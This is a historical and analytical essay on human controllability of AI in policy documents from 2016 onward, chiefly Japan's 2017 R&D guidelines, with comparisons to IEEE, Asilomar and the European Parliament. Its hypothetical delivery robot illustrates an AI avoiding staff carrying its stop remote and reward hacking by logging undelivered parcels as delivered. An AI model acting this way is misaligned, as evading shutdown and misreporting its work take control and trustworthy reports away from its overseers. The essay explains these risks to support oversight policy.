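# Human controllability of AI systems as a principle in the international AI guidelines of 2016 and after

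## What controllability means, and why it entered AI policy in 2016

In AI policy, an AI system is controllable if people, or another system they trust, can intervene in its operation and change or stop what it does. Governments took up controllability as a principle in April 2016, when Japan hosted the G7 information and communication technology ministers in Takamatsu. Sanae Takaichi, Japan's minister for internal affairs and communications, brought a list of eight draft principles for AI research and development, with controllability third. Other international guidelines took up the idea in the following years, and in the 2020s legislators began to write parts of it into binding law.

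The *Proposal of Discussion toward Formulation of AI R&D Guideline*, a meeting handout from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, states the principle as "Ensuring controllability of the AI network system by humans".

The ministry wanted developers to ensure controllability, transparency and security, a stronger demand than the "giving consideration" it wrote of for safety and privacy. It used "AI network system" to mean an information network that has AI as a component, so the principle covers a robot together with the servers, sensors and other programs with which it exchanges data. The principle leaves almost everything else unspecified, including which humans should have control (the maker, the owner, the police or a passer-by), by what means, and how fast. The full guideline of July 2017 named some means, but it did not define "controllability", although its list of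 defined terms includes "AI", "developers" and "users".

### Four ideas and a delivery robot

A grocery delivery robot with a remote stop command, a manual driving mode and a switch on its back is controllable because these features let people change or end what it is doing. It remains controllable even when no one is sitting at the console.

Human oversight means that assigned people watch a system and can correct, override or stop it. The delivery firm has oversight once it hires an operator, shows her the camera feed and gives her the authority to take over. A robot with a perfect stop switch is controllable even when the control room is empty and nobody oversees it. If attentive staff are watching but their stop command takes forty seconds to arrive, the firm has oversight on paper and very little control. Attention also fades, and after a month of uneventful road crossings the operator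 may well approve each one without looking. This is an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

Meaningful human control is control that is informed and effective enough for someone to answer for the result. Campaigners and diplomats first demanded it for weapons. Suppose an operator presses "proceed" for twenty robots at once, based on blurred images. She formally controls all twenty, but if one knocks a child over, it would be odd to blame her, because she never had the information or the time to decide anything.

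A system is corrigible if it does not resist when the people responsible for it correct it or shut it down. Even a grocery robot could resist, without any malice. Suppose its maker trains the software by rewarding completed deliveries. Robots that get stopped complete fewer deliveries, so the training might produce a robot that steers away from staff carrying the stop remote. The remote would still work, but staff could not get close enough to use it. A system that is controllable when purchased may therefore become less so if its own behaviour can weaken the controls.

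The extreme case is loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside anyone's effective control and is hard or impossible to bring back under control. Japanese experts distinguished this from opacity. *OECD (経済協力開発機構) 技術予測フォーラム 報告* (Hirano, 2016), a report on a November 2016 OECD forum, includes slides by Tatsuya Kurosaka of Keio University that briefly define both. Loss of control means that the AI network system runs away and human control becomes "difficult or impossible". Opacity means that the algorithm becomes too obscure for people to control it appropriately. For example, the operator of an opaque delivery robot can still stop it, but she cannot tell when she should.

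A working vocabulary for the means of control arrived with The Conference toward AI Network Society's *Draft AI R&D Guidelines for International Discussions* (2017), the full guideline, and most of it applies easily to the robot:

- Verification is checking that a system meets its formal specification, for example that the robot brakes within two metres. Validation is checking that it does what people really wanted, for example that two metres is short enough on a wet pavement near a school.
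- A closed space is a laboratory or sandbox, with no connection to outside networks, where developers test a system before release.
- Supervision is watching a running system through monitoring or warnings. Countermeasures are ways of acting on it: shutdown, disconnection from the network, repair.
- Reward hacking is meeting the formal goal while defeating the purpose behind it. A robot that earns its reward for each parcel it logs as delivered may drop the parcel in a hedge and log it.

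### The older meaning in control engineering

Engineers had an exact definition of controllability more than half a century before the Takamatsu meeting. It goes back to the mathematician Rudolf Kalman, around 1960. Describe a machine by a list of numbers x, its state, which contains everything about the present that matters for the machine's future. Let u stand for the inputs an operator can choose. In a linear system the state changes according to

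dx/dt = Ax + Bu

where the matrix A describes how the state develops when left alone and the matrix B describes how the inputs push on it. The system is controllable if, for any starting state and any target state, some input u brings it from the one to the other in finite time.

An engineer can check this from A and B alone, before building anything. If the state has n numbers, the engineer writes the matrices B, AB, A²B and so on up to Aⁿ⁻¹B side by side as one wide matrix. The system is controllable exactly when this matrix has n independent columns (rank n). For example, if the delivery robot moves along a straight rail, its state is its position and velocity, and its motor sets its acceleration. B is then the column (0, 1) and AB is the column (1, 0). These two columns are independent and the state has two numbers, so the motor can bring the robot to any position at any speed. If the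 description also includes a second robot with no link to the motor, the state has four numbers but the wide matrix still has only two independent columns. This larger system is not controllable, since no command can move the second robot.

It is hard to see how the ministry could have wanted controllability in Kalman's sense. Kalman's test requires a state that can be written down and a known A and B. The Conference toward AI Network Society defined AI software by its ability to "change its own outputs or programs" while in use, through learning, inference or interaction with its surroundings. A and B would therefore change as the machine runs, in response to data nobody has seen yet. Control theory does extend to nonlinear and time-varying systems, and there are methods for machines with unknown parameters, but these too start from a model whose general form an engineer has supplied. A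 neural network's behaviour depends on a great many numerical weights that training adjusts, and one could declare those weights to be the state. That would be formally acceptable but of little practical use, since there is no agreed way to identify which settings of the weights make a robot careful around pedestrians.

The engineering notion also demands too much in one respect, since steering a system from any state to any other is far more than a pedestrian needs, which is for the machine to stop. But the equation doesn't specify who supplies the input u, so a thief with the remote has exactly as much controllability as the owner. Passing Kalman's test also doesn't mean that an operator can find the right input in time, or can tell what state the machine is in, which engineers treat as a separate property called observability. The policy term kept the general idea of influence through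 inputs and dropped the theorem. When the standards bodies ISO and IEC later defined controllability for AI, they too wrote about the ability to intervene.

### The setting in early 2016

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players of the board game Go, by four games to one. A month later The Japan Times reported the Japanese government's plan for AI principles and mentioned both AlphaGo's victory and concern that AI could eventually threaten humans. *Artificial intelligence rules on agenda for G-7 tech ministers* (2016), published in The Nation the next day, reported that more and more people wanted systems to prevent AI programmes from "running out of control and harming humans". It said the likely principles included emergency stops and a way to "correct wrong trains of thought".

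The work that put controllability on the G7's agenda was under way before AlphaGo drew attention to it. According to Kozuka's *Draft Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Guidelines for International Discussions*, the ministry convened its first study group on the subject in early 2015. That group's June 2015 report already recommended work on principles for research and development.

AIネットワーク化検討会議's *ＡＩネットワーク化が拓く智連社会（ＷＩＮＳ）* (2016), the interim report that the ministry's expert panel published on 15 April, contains the project's own statement of the worry. On its first page, the panel mentioned Go and shogi, the Japanese relative of chess, and the pessimists who expected AI to defeat humanity in intellect, take its jobs and rule it. The panel replied that humans still design these systems and make the rules of the game. That was plainly true in 2016, but it will remain true only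 if people keep the ability to intervene. This is presumably why the panel included controllability, alongside transparency, among the basic ideals of the society it hoped for, and wanted both technical and institutional means to secure that control.

Most members of the 2015 study group expected AI to exceed people in some abilities by 2045, but not to match a human being with a body and a social life. They thought AI might surpass humans in the longer run, but they were not predicting a machine takeover. Takaichi was less guarded at the G7's *Joint Press Conference* (2016), where she passed on the view that AI "will some day match human intelligence".

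AIネットワーク化検討会議 thought people might lose control of AI in three ways, none of which requires superhuman intelligence. Many different AIs might interact on one network and produce an event nobody intended. A system might misbehave after a user or third party modifies it, or after it modifies itself. These concerns arose from deep learning, a technique by which a program works out which features of the data matter, where programmers had previously specified them. Because programmers did not write the resulting rules, they cannot simply read them to find out what the program will do next. The panel classed accidents with self-driving cars and drones as risks whose likelihood and size people can predict. It classed loss of control as an uncertain risk and expected it to appear only in the last of its four stages of development, when people and AI network systems coexist.

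*Issues of Security and Ethical Responsibility that Accompany the Development of AI* (Shiba, 2016) described a "vague sense of uneasiness" among the public, in which lost jobs, physical harm and leaked personal data ran together. The government had a large economic stake in public acceptance. An estimate commissioned by the panel put the direct effect of networked AI at an extra 121 trillion yen of annual output in Japan by 2045. Koichi Hori, a University of Tokyo researcher who sat on a government committee for the guidelines, wrote in *What Can Artificial Intelligence (AI) Be?* (Hori, 2016) that he could neither simply tell people not to worry nor tell them that the worry was reason enough to stop the research.

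### Why the ministries chose soft law

Soft law consists of published norms that states or organisations expect people to follow but that are not legally binding, such as codes of conduct and technical standards. Hard law is backed by regulators and penalties. According to Tsuchiya (2018), Takaichi proposed a "non-regulatory and non-binding international framework" at Takamatsu, and the other countries agreed to lead discussion of one. The model was the OECD's guidelines on privacy and security. The Nation, however, had told its readers to expect rules "with which AI developers will have to comply". The joint declaration that the G7 (2016) adopted mentions AI only once, in a list of emerging technologies beside 5G and robotics, and contains no principle of control.

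In the preface to the 2017 guidelines, the Conference toward AI Network Society explained why it preferred a non-binding text. It wrote that AI technologies are still "in the middle of development", so it is not appropriate to treat the principles as a step towards regulation. Kozuka found no explicit reason in the guidelines, but guessed correctly that the speed of the technology lay behind the choice. Elsewhere in the text, the Conference added that countries need shared guidelines because AI services cross borders through networks, and that developers should not carry an excessive burden.

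The ministry's expert panel, AIネットワーク化検討会議, drew a further argument about uncertain risks from scholars of environmental law. It reasoned that a regulator cannot easily write a rule against a failure whose form it cannot foresee, so governments should supplement rules with economic incentives, public information and self-regulation. This argument supports combining rules with other measures, and the panel did mention duties on businesses to disclose information. But if people may not recover from a failure, not knowing its form is also a reason for precaution. The panel discussed the precautionary principle, noted the criticism that nobody can apply it consistently, and left the matter for further study.

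National habit also mattered. Some European countries have reassured the public about a new technology by imposing strict liability, which makes the operator pay for damage even if no one proves fault. Kozuka points out that this approach never became common in Japan, where mining and nuclear power are rare exceptions. Later slides in *Softlaw v. Hardlaw*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, compare Japan's non-binding norms with a precautionary European Union and a United States of "permissionless innovation". The comparison is too neat, but it does show how the Japanese side liked to see itself.

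Whether a voluntary norm works depends on who gains by following it. Hori wanted guidelines that manufacturers would benefit from following. It is uncertain whether they would benefit from making their robots controllable. A stop switch is cheap and customers may ask for one, but an operator for every few robots is expensive. A robot that halts whenever someone is in doubt also delivers fewer groceries than a competitor's robot.

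## How Japan's principle was drafted, April 2016 to July 2017

Between April 2016 and July 2017 the drafters replaced nearly every word of the controllability principle. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications began with "ensuring" control "by humans". In the final guidelines the Conference toward AI Network Society wrote instead that "Developers should pay attention to the controllability of AI systems." The wording changed in stages:

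| Date | Verb | What people should be able to control | Who has control |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2016 | ensure | the AI network system | humans |
| June 2016 | ensure | the AI network system | humans |
| December 2016 | ensure | the AI network system | nobody named in the principle; "humans or other trustworthy AI" in the explanation |
| June and July 2017 | pay attention to | AI systems | as in December |

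"Pay attention to" is weaker than "ensure", because a developer who carefully considers a stop switch and decides against it has still paid attention. Deleting "by humans" allowed for machines that supervise other machines.

What people should be able to control also changed, though less noticeably. In April 2016 the principle covered the delivery robot and its whole network. By July 2017 it covered only the robot, because the July text defined an AI system as a product that contains AI software, such as a robot or a cloud service. The Conference moved coverage of the network to a new principle on collaboration, where it advised developers to watch for unintended events when their systems interact with other people's.

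The earlier wording used "ensuring" without a subject, so it was unclear who was responsible for control. The July text is more precise only in that it assigns this responsibility to developers.

### What the G7 ministers agreed to

In its Takamatsu handout, the ministry wrote that it was necessary to "begin discussions and considerations" toward an international guideline, and offered the eight principles as possible contents. The other ministers accepted the talks, but the ministers' joint declaration left out the eight principles. In its preface to the 2017 guidelines, the Conference toward AI Network Society recorded that the G7 countries would "continue to lead the discussions" of the principles and guidelines, with help from bodies such as the OECD. The agreement at Takamatsu mentioned in later Japanese documents can only mean an agreement to keep discussing, since no other G7 government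 had promised there that people would be able to control AI.

Japanese officials presented their work at the OECD in November 2016 and May 2017. In March 2017 the ministry brought officials and researchers from the United States and Europe to the University of Tokyo for two days. The reorganised AIネットワーク化検討会議 later reported that participants there broadly agreed on a non-binding approach and on the importance of seven concerns, including controllability. The organisers wrote that summary, so it is weak evidence of what their guests thought.

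On 20 June 2016 AIネットワーク化検討会議, the expert panel behind the April interim report, published its final report, Report 2016. It kept the interim report's wording of the controllability principle, including "by humans", and described its eight principles as a minimum that others could add to, cut or merge.

The panel had also changed its mind about how soon loss of control needed attention. In April it had put loss of control in the last of its four stages of development. For Report 2016 its members wrote twenty scenarios about networked robots, eight of them about failures of function such as hacking, opacity and loss of control, and twelve about law and people's rights. From these they concluded that local losses of control needed a response soon, and that fixing each machine separately would not be enough because an accident in one system could spread to others through the network. Their successors,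 a little oddly, later narrowed the principle from the network to the single system.

### Who sat on the panels

Kozuka traces three panels run by the ministry's Institute for Information and Communications Policy. The 2015 study group's twelve members were engineers, economists and industry representatives, and none were lawyers. AIネットワーク化検討会議, which Kozuka translates as the "Conference to Examine Networked AI", had forty-seven members, including a few lawyers. In October 2016 the ministry reorganised it into the Conference toward AI Network Society, with thirty-four members, four advisers, one sub-group for the principles and another for impact assessment. The Conference and its sub-groups met fifteen times between then and June 2017.

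Industry was well represented. The membership lists in ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議's *報告書2017（案）* (2017), an overview the Conference published under its Japanese name, include the presidents or chairmen of NTT Data, NEC, Hitachi, Fujitsu and Microsoft Japan, along with people from Google and IBM Japan. They also include a representative of a group that promotes technology for the elderly. Preferred Networks, one of Japan's best-known deep-learning companies, is not on the lists of June 2017. The lists don't record whether the company left in protest, declined to join or was never invited, so its absence alone is not evidence of an objection.

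Companies on the Conference differed over how strict the rules should be. Toshio Iwamoto, the president of NTT Data, suggested that once AI networks become part of society's infrastructure, AI below a certain standard should perhaps not be allowed to connect at all. His suggestion went well beyond anything in the final text. Hitoshi Mitomo, the vice-chair and a Waseda University professor, by contrast, warned that too much stress on risk would give an unhappy impression, and wanted the guidelines to present AI first as a means to a better society. A representative of IBM Japan's member asked the drafters to consider benefits as well as risks.

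Kozuka notes that the Cabinet had adopted its own vision of a networked future, "Society 5.0", on the advice of a council that the Cabinet Office administers. The ministry had started its study earlier and separately, so someone would have to fit its conclusions into the Cabinet's plan. In May 2017 the Cabinet endorsed international discussion of how to govern AI networks, but this was again support only for discussion, and the guidelines remained the work of one ministry's panel.

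### The redraft of December 2016

On 13 December 2016 the ministry officials who formed the secretariat of the reorganised AIネットワーク化検討会議 circulated an issues paper for the guidelines. The principle now read, in Japanese, "ensure the controllability of the AI network system". The officials had dropped "by humans" from the wording of Report 2016, which they quoted in full elsewhere in the paper. They gave no reason for the deletion in their summary of the issues.

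The most likely reason for the new wording appears a few lines below it, where the officials proposed that controllability should last as long as the system is in use, through effective supervision and countermeasures by "humans or other trustworthy AI". If AI may do the supervising, it is no longer quite accurate to call this a principle of control by humans. People could still be said to have control if they choose the supervising AI and can overrule it, but the officials did not write this condition into the principle or explain what makes an AI trustworthy.

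In other respects the December paper was the strictest version of the principle that the ministry's officials ever wrote. They proposed that when loss of control was likely, or its likelihood was uncertain, developers should have to experiment in a closed space before anyone used the AI in ordinary life. The developers would use the results to assess the risk. The April interim report had classed the likelihood of loss of control as uncertain, so taken literally, the proposal would have covered most new learning systems. The officials also suggested a clause requiring verification and validation in advance, for controllability as well as for security and safety.

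The paper shows what the secretariat was prepared to consider, but it was not yet a commitment by the ministry. Officials write such papers to collect opinions, and nearly every proposal in this one ends with the Japanese equivalent of "should we not?"

The officials also had to decide where to put controllability in the list. *「AI開発ガイドライン」（仮称）の策定に向けて整理した論点に関する意見募集について（報告）* (2017), a progress report by the ministry (総務省), groups transparency and controllability as answers to risks peculiar to AI, security and safety as answers to engineering risks, and privacy and ethics as answers to legal and social risks. The officials considered putting transparency and controllability first. They also saw a case for opening with the new principle of collaboration, which would make clear that the guidelines were about networks and would show benefits as well as risks. Several members had said that the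 order mattered, and one of them, Fumio Shimpo, said that it sends a message. Collaboration went first in the end, so the comments on the principles discuss compatible data formats and patent licences before controllability.

### Procurement, certification and liability

A voluntary principle works only if people have a reason to follow it. The December paper contained fairly concrete ideas for giving them one, and the officials wanted to include those ideas in an OECD recommendation to governments.

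The simplest was for governments to set conditions based on the principles when they bought AI or funded AI research. For example, a city that ordered fifty grocery robots could require a working remote stop.

The more ambitious idea combined certification with liability. A developer would volunteer information about its AI, and an independent body would assess the AI against the principles and certify it. If a shop bought a certified robot and the robot knocked over a pedestrian, the law would reduce or cancel the shop's liability, perhaps by treating the shop as free of negligence because it had relied on the certificate. Shops would prefer certified robots because they carried less legal risk, which would give makers a reason to seek certification and fit a stop switch without a regulator ordering them to.

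This would have helped solve the problem Hori had raised when he asked for guidelines that manufacturers would benefit from following. But if the shop doesn't pay, the pedestrian needs compensation from someone else. The officials suggested, under the principle of accountability, that the guidelines should cover the developer's responsibility and how it related to the user's. They did not work out who would compensate the victim when a certified robot fails in a way that neither the shop nor the maker could have foreseen, which is the most important case for a machine that keeps learning after it is sold.

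The officials set two limits. Some interests, such as human rights, were not to be bargained over in a market scheme, and governments should consider separate arrangements for them. The officials also thought it too early even to consider binding law, since AI was in its infancy, and suggested that governments wait at least until harm became clearly likely. This test is problematic for a risk such as loss of control, because an accident may be the first clear sign of the danger.

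By January 総務省 had put all of these ideas out for public comment, but by June they were gone. The list of future tasks in the overview by ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議 does not include procurement conditions, certification or a reduction of users' liability, and the overview does not explain why. The remaining plan is to study how developers might volunteer information to users, how to protect users through insurance or similar means, and how to divide responsibility after an accident. Insurance would compensate the injured pedestrian, but it would give makers a reason to build controllable robots only if insurers charged less to cover them.

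### From "ensure" to "pay attention to"

The ministry invited comments on a revised issues paper from 28 December 2016 to 31 January 2017, and industry, universities and the public responded. It invited comments on the draft report and guidelines from 14 June to 7 July 2017. These dates only partly support the idea that the comments led to softer wording.

The phrase "by humans" was gone by 13 December, two weeks before the first consultation opened, so public comments cannot have caused that change. The second consultation cannot have caused the change to a weaker verb either, because the draft that the reorganised AIネットワーク化検討会議 published in June 2017 already had "pay attention to". The members made only minor changes after that, such as fuller explanations. The verb must therefore have changed between mid-December and mid-June.

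The final report of the reorganised AIネットワーク化検討会議 suggests that the principle's change of verb came out of the first consultation. In a chapter on their response to the comments "and other matters", the members wrote that the guidelines would not set standards for developers to comply with. The guidelines would instead offer non-binding guidance on matters that developers should attend to, and developers would account to users for what they had done. The Japanese verb for "attend to" here is 留意する, which also replaced "ensure" in the principle. This is good evidence that the new verb came from a general decision about what kind of document the guidelines should be. Transparency and security, the other two principles that had begun with "ensure", got the same verb, so controllability was not singled out. In the chapter, the members do not argue that developers could not ensure control, and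 they do not explain why "by humans" was removed.

The members gave a separate reason for the phrase "to the extent possible". They wanted the guidelines to be technologically neutral, so that they would not hold back any particular technique, such as deep learning, or way of working, such as agile development, in which programmers release software in small, frequent steps. Expectations of developers can therefore vary with the technique.

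Under the guidelines, developers are therefore expected to have a great deal of control over a robot that follows a short list of written rules, but less over one that uses a neural network nobody can read, because less is possible. The awkward result is that the guidelines are least demanding for the systems that are hardest to control, which are the ones that prompted the worry in the first place. In the members' defence, nobody in 2017 knew how to provide full control over deep learning, and developers would probably have ignored a guideline that demanded it. But the members did not take the middle course of asking developers to limit what a system may do where control is not possible.

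They also disagreed about which systems to cover. Some thought the guidelines should deal only with AI as autonomous as a human being, and others wanted to restrict them to specialised systems without autonomy. The majority preferred to define AI software by its ability to change while in use, because such changes can create risks that the developer cannot foresee or restrain. This definition would include artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broad abilities like a person's, if it were ever developed. A minority, whom the report does not name, objected that it was far off, that there was little need to include it, and that including it might restrict the freedom of research. The majority replied that the line between specialised and general AI may not be sharp, that experts disagreed about the timing, and that developers would not win public trust by ignoring people's fears.

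The guidelines' definition of AI also excludes robots whose software never changes, however often they malfunction.

### The July 2017 comment, clause by clause

The Conference toward AI Network Society published the final guidelines on 28 July 2017. A comment under each principle explains it. The comment on controllability has only three sentences, and much of its content is in two footnotes.

In the opening sentence, "it is encouraged that developers make efforts to conduct verification and validation" in advance to assess the risks to controllability. In December the officials had considered making the same tests necessary. The words "encouraged" and "make efforts" both make the new version weaker.

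In one footnote, the Conference credited the distinction between verification and validation to a 2015 research agenda from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit. In the other, it gave two examples of what to look for. The first was reward hacking, for which it cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues. A delivery robot that drops a parcel of groceries in a hedge and logs it as delivered passes verification if the specification mentions only the log. Validation should catch the failure because the people checking ask whether the groceries arrived.

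The footnote's other example is harder to test for. A system may come to behave in ways its developers never intended, because its outputs or programs change as it learns in use. Developers can look for signs that a system is likely to change in this way, but they cannot inspect behaviour it has not yet learned. The Conference recognised this difficulty in its definition of AI, but it attached the example to a recommendation for testing in advance. The comment does not ask for tests to be repeated after release.

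The middle sentence describes experiments in a closed space as "one of the conceivable methods" of assessing risk before practical use. In December, such experiments had been a proposed requirement for systems whose risk was likely or uncertain. By July they were a suggestion, but for every system covered by the guidelines. The Conference limited the principle of transparency to systems that might affect someone's life, body, freedom, privacy or property, and the principle of safety to systems that might do harm through moving parts or similar devices. It put no such limit on the principle of controllability, which therefore applies to a music recommender as well as to a crane.

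The comment's main point, in its last sentence, is that developers should, to the extent possible given the technology, pay attention to whether supervision and countermeasures by humans or other trustworthy AI systems "are effective". The countermeasures listed are shutdown, disconnection and repair.

The Conference's use of the word "effective" matters because a developer could otherwise comply by providing a stop switch that nobody can reach. The word leads the developer to consider what happens when somebody presses the switch. For the grocery robot, this would mean finding out how long the stop command takes to arrive, whether the operator notices the warning in time, and whether a halted robot blocks an ambulance. The sentence also keeps the word "ensure", since developers should do all this "in order to ensure" controllability, but ensuring it is now the purpose of the instruction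 rather than the instruction itself.

The comment does not say what should happen if the tests go badly or the stop command arrives too late. A developer who has made the effort and paid the attention it asks for has done everything in the comment and may release the robot. The Conference (ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議) set no minimum speed for a shutdown and did not say who may order one. It also left "trustworthy" undefined, although it knew that machine supervisors were not ready. Its June overview listed technology with which one AI can monitor, warn, stop, disconnect or repair another as a subject for future research. Readers could easily miss the reference to supervision by another AI, and Kozuka's summary of the principle mentions only human supervision.

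### The exemption for closed spaces

The guidelines cover AI that can be connected to a network, and only its development once it is connected. They exclude work inside a closed space with sufficient security. The Conference gave academic freedom and the size of the effect on society as reasons. This is sensible enough, since a robot that learns to drive in a walled yard with no network connection can hardly cause an accident in another country, and researchers need somewhere to try things that may go wrong.

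In December the officials had described such a space as a laboratory, or something like it, with measures to stop the inside and the outside world from affecting each other. The Conference's July text is less exact. It refers only to laboratories or sandboxes "in which security is sufficiently ensured", and leaves the developer to judge what is sufficient.

In its comment on controllability, the Conference recommended experiments in a closed space before release, but its rule on scope exempts development in a closed space from the guidelines. The December officials had foreseen this inconsistency. They proposed reminding developers in closed spaces to prepare, so that their AI would meet the principles by the time they connected it to an outside network or put it to practical use. That reminder would have linked the recommendation to the rule on scope, but the July rule does not include it.

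The guidelines apply only to developers, including firms that run services with AI they built themselves. A shop that buys a robot is a user, and so is a firm that offers a service with another company's AI. Because AI changes in use, the Conference accepted that users would also have things to attend to, and proposed separate guidelines for them. Until the ministry's panel adopted principles for use in 2018, the principle of control gave no role to users, who were the people most likely to be near a robot when it went wrong.

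### State-induced self-regulation

Kozuka calls the guidelines "state-induced self-regulation", in which the state brings people together, writes down what good conduct looks like and leaves developers to regulate themselves. He contrasts this with the European Parliament, where some members pressed for legislation on robots, and he treats the absence of legal and liability issues as a feature of the Japanese approach. He also sees the guidelines as an unusually strong commitment by the Japanese government to the good governance of a technology, and points out that norms against harmful uses help a new technology win public consent.

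The label describes the state's role better than the developers'. In ordinary self-regulation, an industry body adopts a code, and members who break it face at least some embarrassment in front of their competitors. Company executives sat on the Conference, but the guidelines set up no body to adopt the text, no register of firms that follow it and nobody to receive complaints. The only mechanism is accountability. Developers should "make efforts" to explain themselves to users and others, and the reorganised Conference on Networking among AIs took this to include explaining how they have dealt with the principles. A customer who asks the robot's maker how it stops the robot may therefore get an answer. The customer can buy from someone else if the answer is poor, but the pedestrian, who bought nothing, has no such choice.

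Kozuka reads some of the principles as more demanding than their verbs suggest. On his reading, the principle of transparency does not excuse a developer whose AI becomes harmful through learning after the programming is finished, and the developer should make it possible to find out afterwards how this happened. If he is right, transparency would let people trace how a robot went wrong even when testing in advance could not have found the fault. That would help prevent later accidents, but it would not stop one already under way.

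Even a text without sanctions may help developers in court. A maker accused of negligence could produce its test records and point out that it did what the government's experts recommended, and a judge might accept this as evidence of reasonable care. The guidelines would then work as an informal safe harbour, a set of steps that protects those who take them. The protection would be uncertain, because no court has to accept it and because the text is vague. A maker can easily claim to "pay attention", so a sceptical judge may give the claim little weight. The certification scheme of December 2016 would have given firmer protection, but to the shop that bought the robot, and only after an outsider had checked the robot against the principles.

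## Human control in other documents of 2016 to 2018

On 13 December 2016 Japanese officials circulated the strictest version of their controllability principle. IEEE, a professional association of engineers with over 400,000 members, released *Ethically Aligned Design* (2016) for public comment the same day. Within eight months a conference in California, the European Parliament and China's State Council had also produced texts that addressed control of AI. Diplomats in Geneva had been debating human control of weapons since 2014.

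The documents used similar words about control to mean different things. Some called for people to be able to stop a machine, and others called for people to decide what to hand over to it. The Chinese government used such words partly to mean that China should not depend on foreign suppliers.

### IEEE: control as a research task

More than a hundred people worked on the IEEE text, in committees that each wrote a chapter. The committee on general principles chose human benefit, responsibility, transparency, and education as its four principles, and did not include control. It came closest to control when it demanded that systems be "verifiably safe and secure throughout their operational lifetime". This demand goes further in one respect than the Japanese guidelines, whose comment on controllability calls only for tests before release.

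The committee for the chapter on artificial general intelligence recommended that all AI research teams work to make their systems corrigible, ideally to the point where a system helps its operators shut it down or modify it. The Japanese comment on controllability does not mention the possibility that the system itself could obstruct human control.

The committee also wanted the main defence to be a system with no reason to cause trouble, and treated sealed test environments, monitoring, tripwires and limits on a system's actions as fail-safes. It would not call a system "safe by design" if the system had strong incentives to manipulate its operators and failed to do so only because it lacked the means. In the case of the delivery robot that learned to avoid staff carrying the stop remote, a maker following the Japanese guidelines could simply supply a remote with a longer range. The IEEE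 committee would want the maker to change the training so that the robot gains nothing by keeping away.

Its reason for starting early was that safety is hard to add later. It compared AI with the programming language C, whose designers marked the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length. This saved memory but left programs vulnerable to buffer overflows, which were still among the most common and damaging software flaws decades later.

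The committee advised that highly capable systems be corrigible, meaning that they accept human correction. Nobody in 2016 knew how to build such a system, so the committee could do little more than cite theoretical papers and ask for research. It also wanted good outcomes to depend as little as possible on the virtue of the operators. It did not explain how to reconcile this aim with corrigibility, since a system that always accepts correction is only as good as the people correcting it.

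The IEEE committee's advice on review boards was more practical. It recommended that organisations set up boards of impartial experts and decide in advance which events would trigger a special review, such as rapid self-improvement or "a failure of corrigibility". The Japanese guidelines do not specify what should happen after a bad test result. The IEEE committee at least called for a review, though it did not give the boards power to stop a project.

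IEEE revised the text in December 2017 (Version 2) and again in March 2019 (the "1st edition"), according to the *Comparison of AI guidelines* that Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications compiled in August 2019. The 1st edition has eight general principles, and control is still not one of them.

### Asilomar: choosing what to delegate

In January 2017 researchers, executives and academics met at Asilomar, California, and agreed on 23 principles, which the Future of Life Institute published as the *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017). The institute kept a principle only if at least 90 per cent of the participants supported it, which probably helps to explain why several of them are so open to interpretation.

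Under Principle 16 of the Asilomar AI Principles, "Human Control", humans should "choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems", in order to achieve goals that humans have chosen. They make this choice before the system starts, so a grocery firm that decides to let its delivery robots pick their own routes has complied even if nobody can stop a robot later. On a generous reading, choosing "how" to delegate includes keeping a way to take the decision back, but the principle does not state this. It also does not specify which humans should choose, although the robots share the pavement with pedestrians who did not delegate anything.

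MIC nevertheless put this principle in the same row of its comparison as Japan's own principle of controllability, under the label "Human intervention and Controllability". The row also includes the ministry's guidelines for users of AI, under which people may have to decide whether to use an AI's judgement "in cases where it is necessary and possible". The ministry thus treated two abilities as one value, although a firm can have either without the other. For example, a bank clerk may be able to reject a program's advice on a loan but not to switch the program off.

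Under Asilomar Principle 17, "Non-subversion", those who gain power by controlling highly advanced AI should respect and improve the social and civic processes on which a healthy society depends, and not subvert them. The Asilomar participants were worried about the owners of AI systems, since controllability may make matters worse for everyone else if a government or a company has perfect control over a very powerful system. The Japanese principle of security covers a different risk, calling on developers to consider whether unauthorised outsiders, such as a thief who takes a robot's remote, could steer a system.

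Principle 22 is the only one of the three that uses "must". Systems that improve or copy themselves in a way that could lead to a rapid increase in quality or quantity "must be subject to strict safety and control measures". The participants did not explain what would count as strict or who should apply the measures. Signatories did not have to change anything to comply in 2017, because none of them had such a system.

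### The European Parliament and the kill switch

Mady Delvaux, a Socialist member of the European Parliament from Luxembourg, was responsible for its *Draft Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules* (2016), dated 31 May 2016, a month after the Takamatsu meeting. In January 2017 journalists picked out one detail of her proposal, and *Robots need 'kill switches', warn Euro MPs* (2017) reported that Europe urgently needed rules "such as 'kill switches'".

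The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, adopted on 16 February 2017, mentions kill switches only in its annex, as one of thirteen items in a model "licence" for designers. Under the licence, designers "should integrate obvious opt-out mechanisms (kill switches)" that are "consistent with reasonable design objectives". The licence is part of a charter built around a voluntary code, so a designer who left out the switch would break no law. Robohub's *EU needs to take the lead on regulating robots and artificial intelligence* described the purpose as letting people turn robots off in emergencies.

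In the body of the resolution, Parliament used much stronger language, calling it essential "to guarantee that humans have control over intelligent machines at all times". Probably no self-driving car could meet this standard, because when a driver has to take over without warning, nobody has useful control of the car during the few seconds she needs to react. Parliament itself called the driver's reaction time in such cases vitally important.

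Parliament was more exact about surgery. It wanted robots to have only "supervised autonomy", with a human surgeon always planning the treatment and making the final decision to carry it out. Because this rule specifies who must make which decisions, a hospital could check whether it complies in a way that it could not with a requirement for control "at all times".

The annex also calls reversibility "a necessary condition of controllability" and says robots should have a model of which actions they can undo, and how. This is right in Kalman's engineering sense, which includes steering a system back to where it was. In the policy sense, however, the delivery robot with the stop remote remains controllable after it has driven over a box of eggs, because people can still stop it even if they can't undo the damage. Reversibility still matters because a stop command has to arrive before any action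 that cannot be undone.

Elsewhere, Parliament recognised that switching a machine off can be dangerous, warning that hacking or switching off a device inside a patient's body could endanger the patient's life. An "obvious" kill switch would be a bad idea on such a device, and the phrase about reasonable design objectives allows designers to omit it. Unfortunately, the phrase could also allow the maker of a grocery robot to omit the switch for the sake of appearance.

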